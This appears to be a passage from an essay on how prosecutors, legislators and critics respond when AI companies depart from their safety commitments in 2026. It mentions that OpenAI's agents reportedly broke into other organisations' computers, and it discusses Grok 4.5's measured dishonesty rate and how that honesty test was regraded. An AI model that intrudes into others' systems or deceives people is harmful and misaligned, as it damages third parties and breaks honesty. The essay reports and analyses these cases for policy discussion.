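Responses may depend on how much harm a departure does, and very little on whether the company broke a commitment. California provides the best comparison. In February 2026 the attorney general's office was told that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, and took no known action. In November it sued OpenAI, partly over monitoring that the same framework allegedly promised. The main difference was that, between February and November, OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

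If harm explains the difference, the weak response in February was not a sign of growing tolerance. Prosecutors may always have given low priority to departures that hurt nobody.

Senator Brian Schatz has also become more insistent, but about a different matter. In 2024 he and four colleagues asked OpenAI whether it would keep its pledge of computing power. In late 2026, after staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, he called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. His demand for action did not depend on whether a company had broken a promise.

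The lawsuits and investigations since mid-2026 refute the claim that every audience is becoming more tolerant. California's main legal claim rests on a law that existed throughout 2025, so a new power to sue does not explain the change. But prosecutors can become stricter about break-ins while everyone else becomes more relaxed about late safety reports, so the second premise could be true of late reports but false of security failures.

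Critics may also have turned to larger issues. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Critics who want outsiders to test every model have less reason to focus on the date of one company's report.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that the industry needed to look beyond specific rules and laws to its culture. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Robinson admitting that such a resignation had become "something of a cliché". This is the most direct evidence that an insider expected the audience to be tired of these warnings. But Robinson soon explained his reasons on a popular podcast, The Ezra Klein Show, so people had not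 stopped listening. The experiments on repeated wrongdoing also suggest that habituation alone has only a small effect.

There is more evidence that shared interest is a motive, but little evidence that it has changed anyone's response. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that AI companies hired several prominent economists, philosophers and policy experts in the first half of 2026. One was Dean Ball, who joined OpenAI in June and whose defence of SB 53's lack of detailed rules appears in Gallagher's essay. Outside experts who hope for such jobs have a reason to be polite about AI companies, and each hire leaves fewer experts outside them.

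xAI's rivals may have acquired a reason of their own. Park reports that Google pays SpaceXAI $920 million a month for computing power and that Anthropic pays it about $1.25 billion. If these figures are right, an Anthropic researcher who criticised Grok 4.5 would have been criticising one of the company's most important suppliers, which may not have been true when Samuel Marks criticised Grok 4. That is only a possible motive, because nobody has shown that it kept anyone quiet.

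Finally, observers may respond less because a standard deserved to change. Anthropic had good evidence that its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, so some critics who accepted parts of its revision had learned something rather than merely grown used to weaker promises. This would be a reason to reject the third premise, at least for those critics.

xAI's honesty limit is a harder case. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), the company reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a regraded version of the MASK test, which no longer counts obvious role-playing as lying. That correction is reasonable, since a model that plays a character is not necessarily trying to deceive anyone, though it also makes the score impossible to compare with the earlier ones. Critics had already argued in 2025 that the test had almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so they may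 have seen little reason to defend the limit. They had more reason to object to another change in the same card, where the company calls the score "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".
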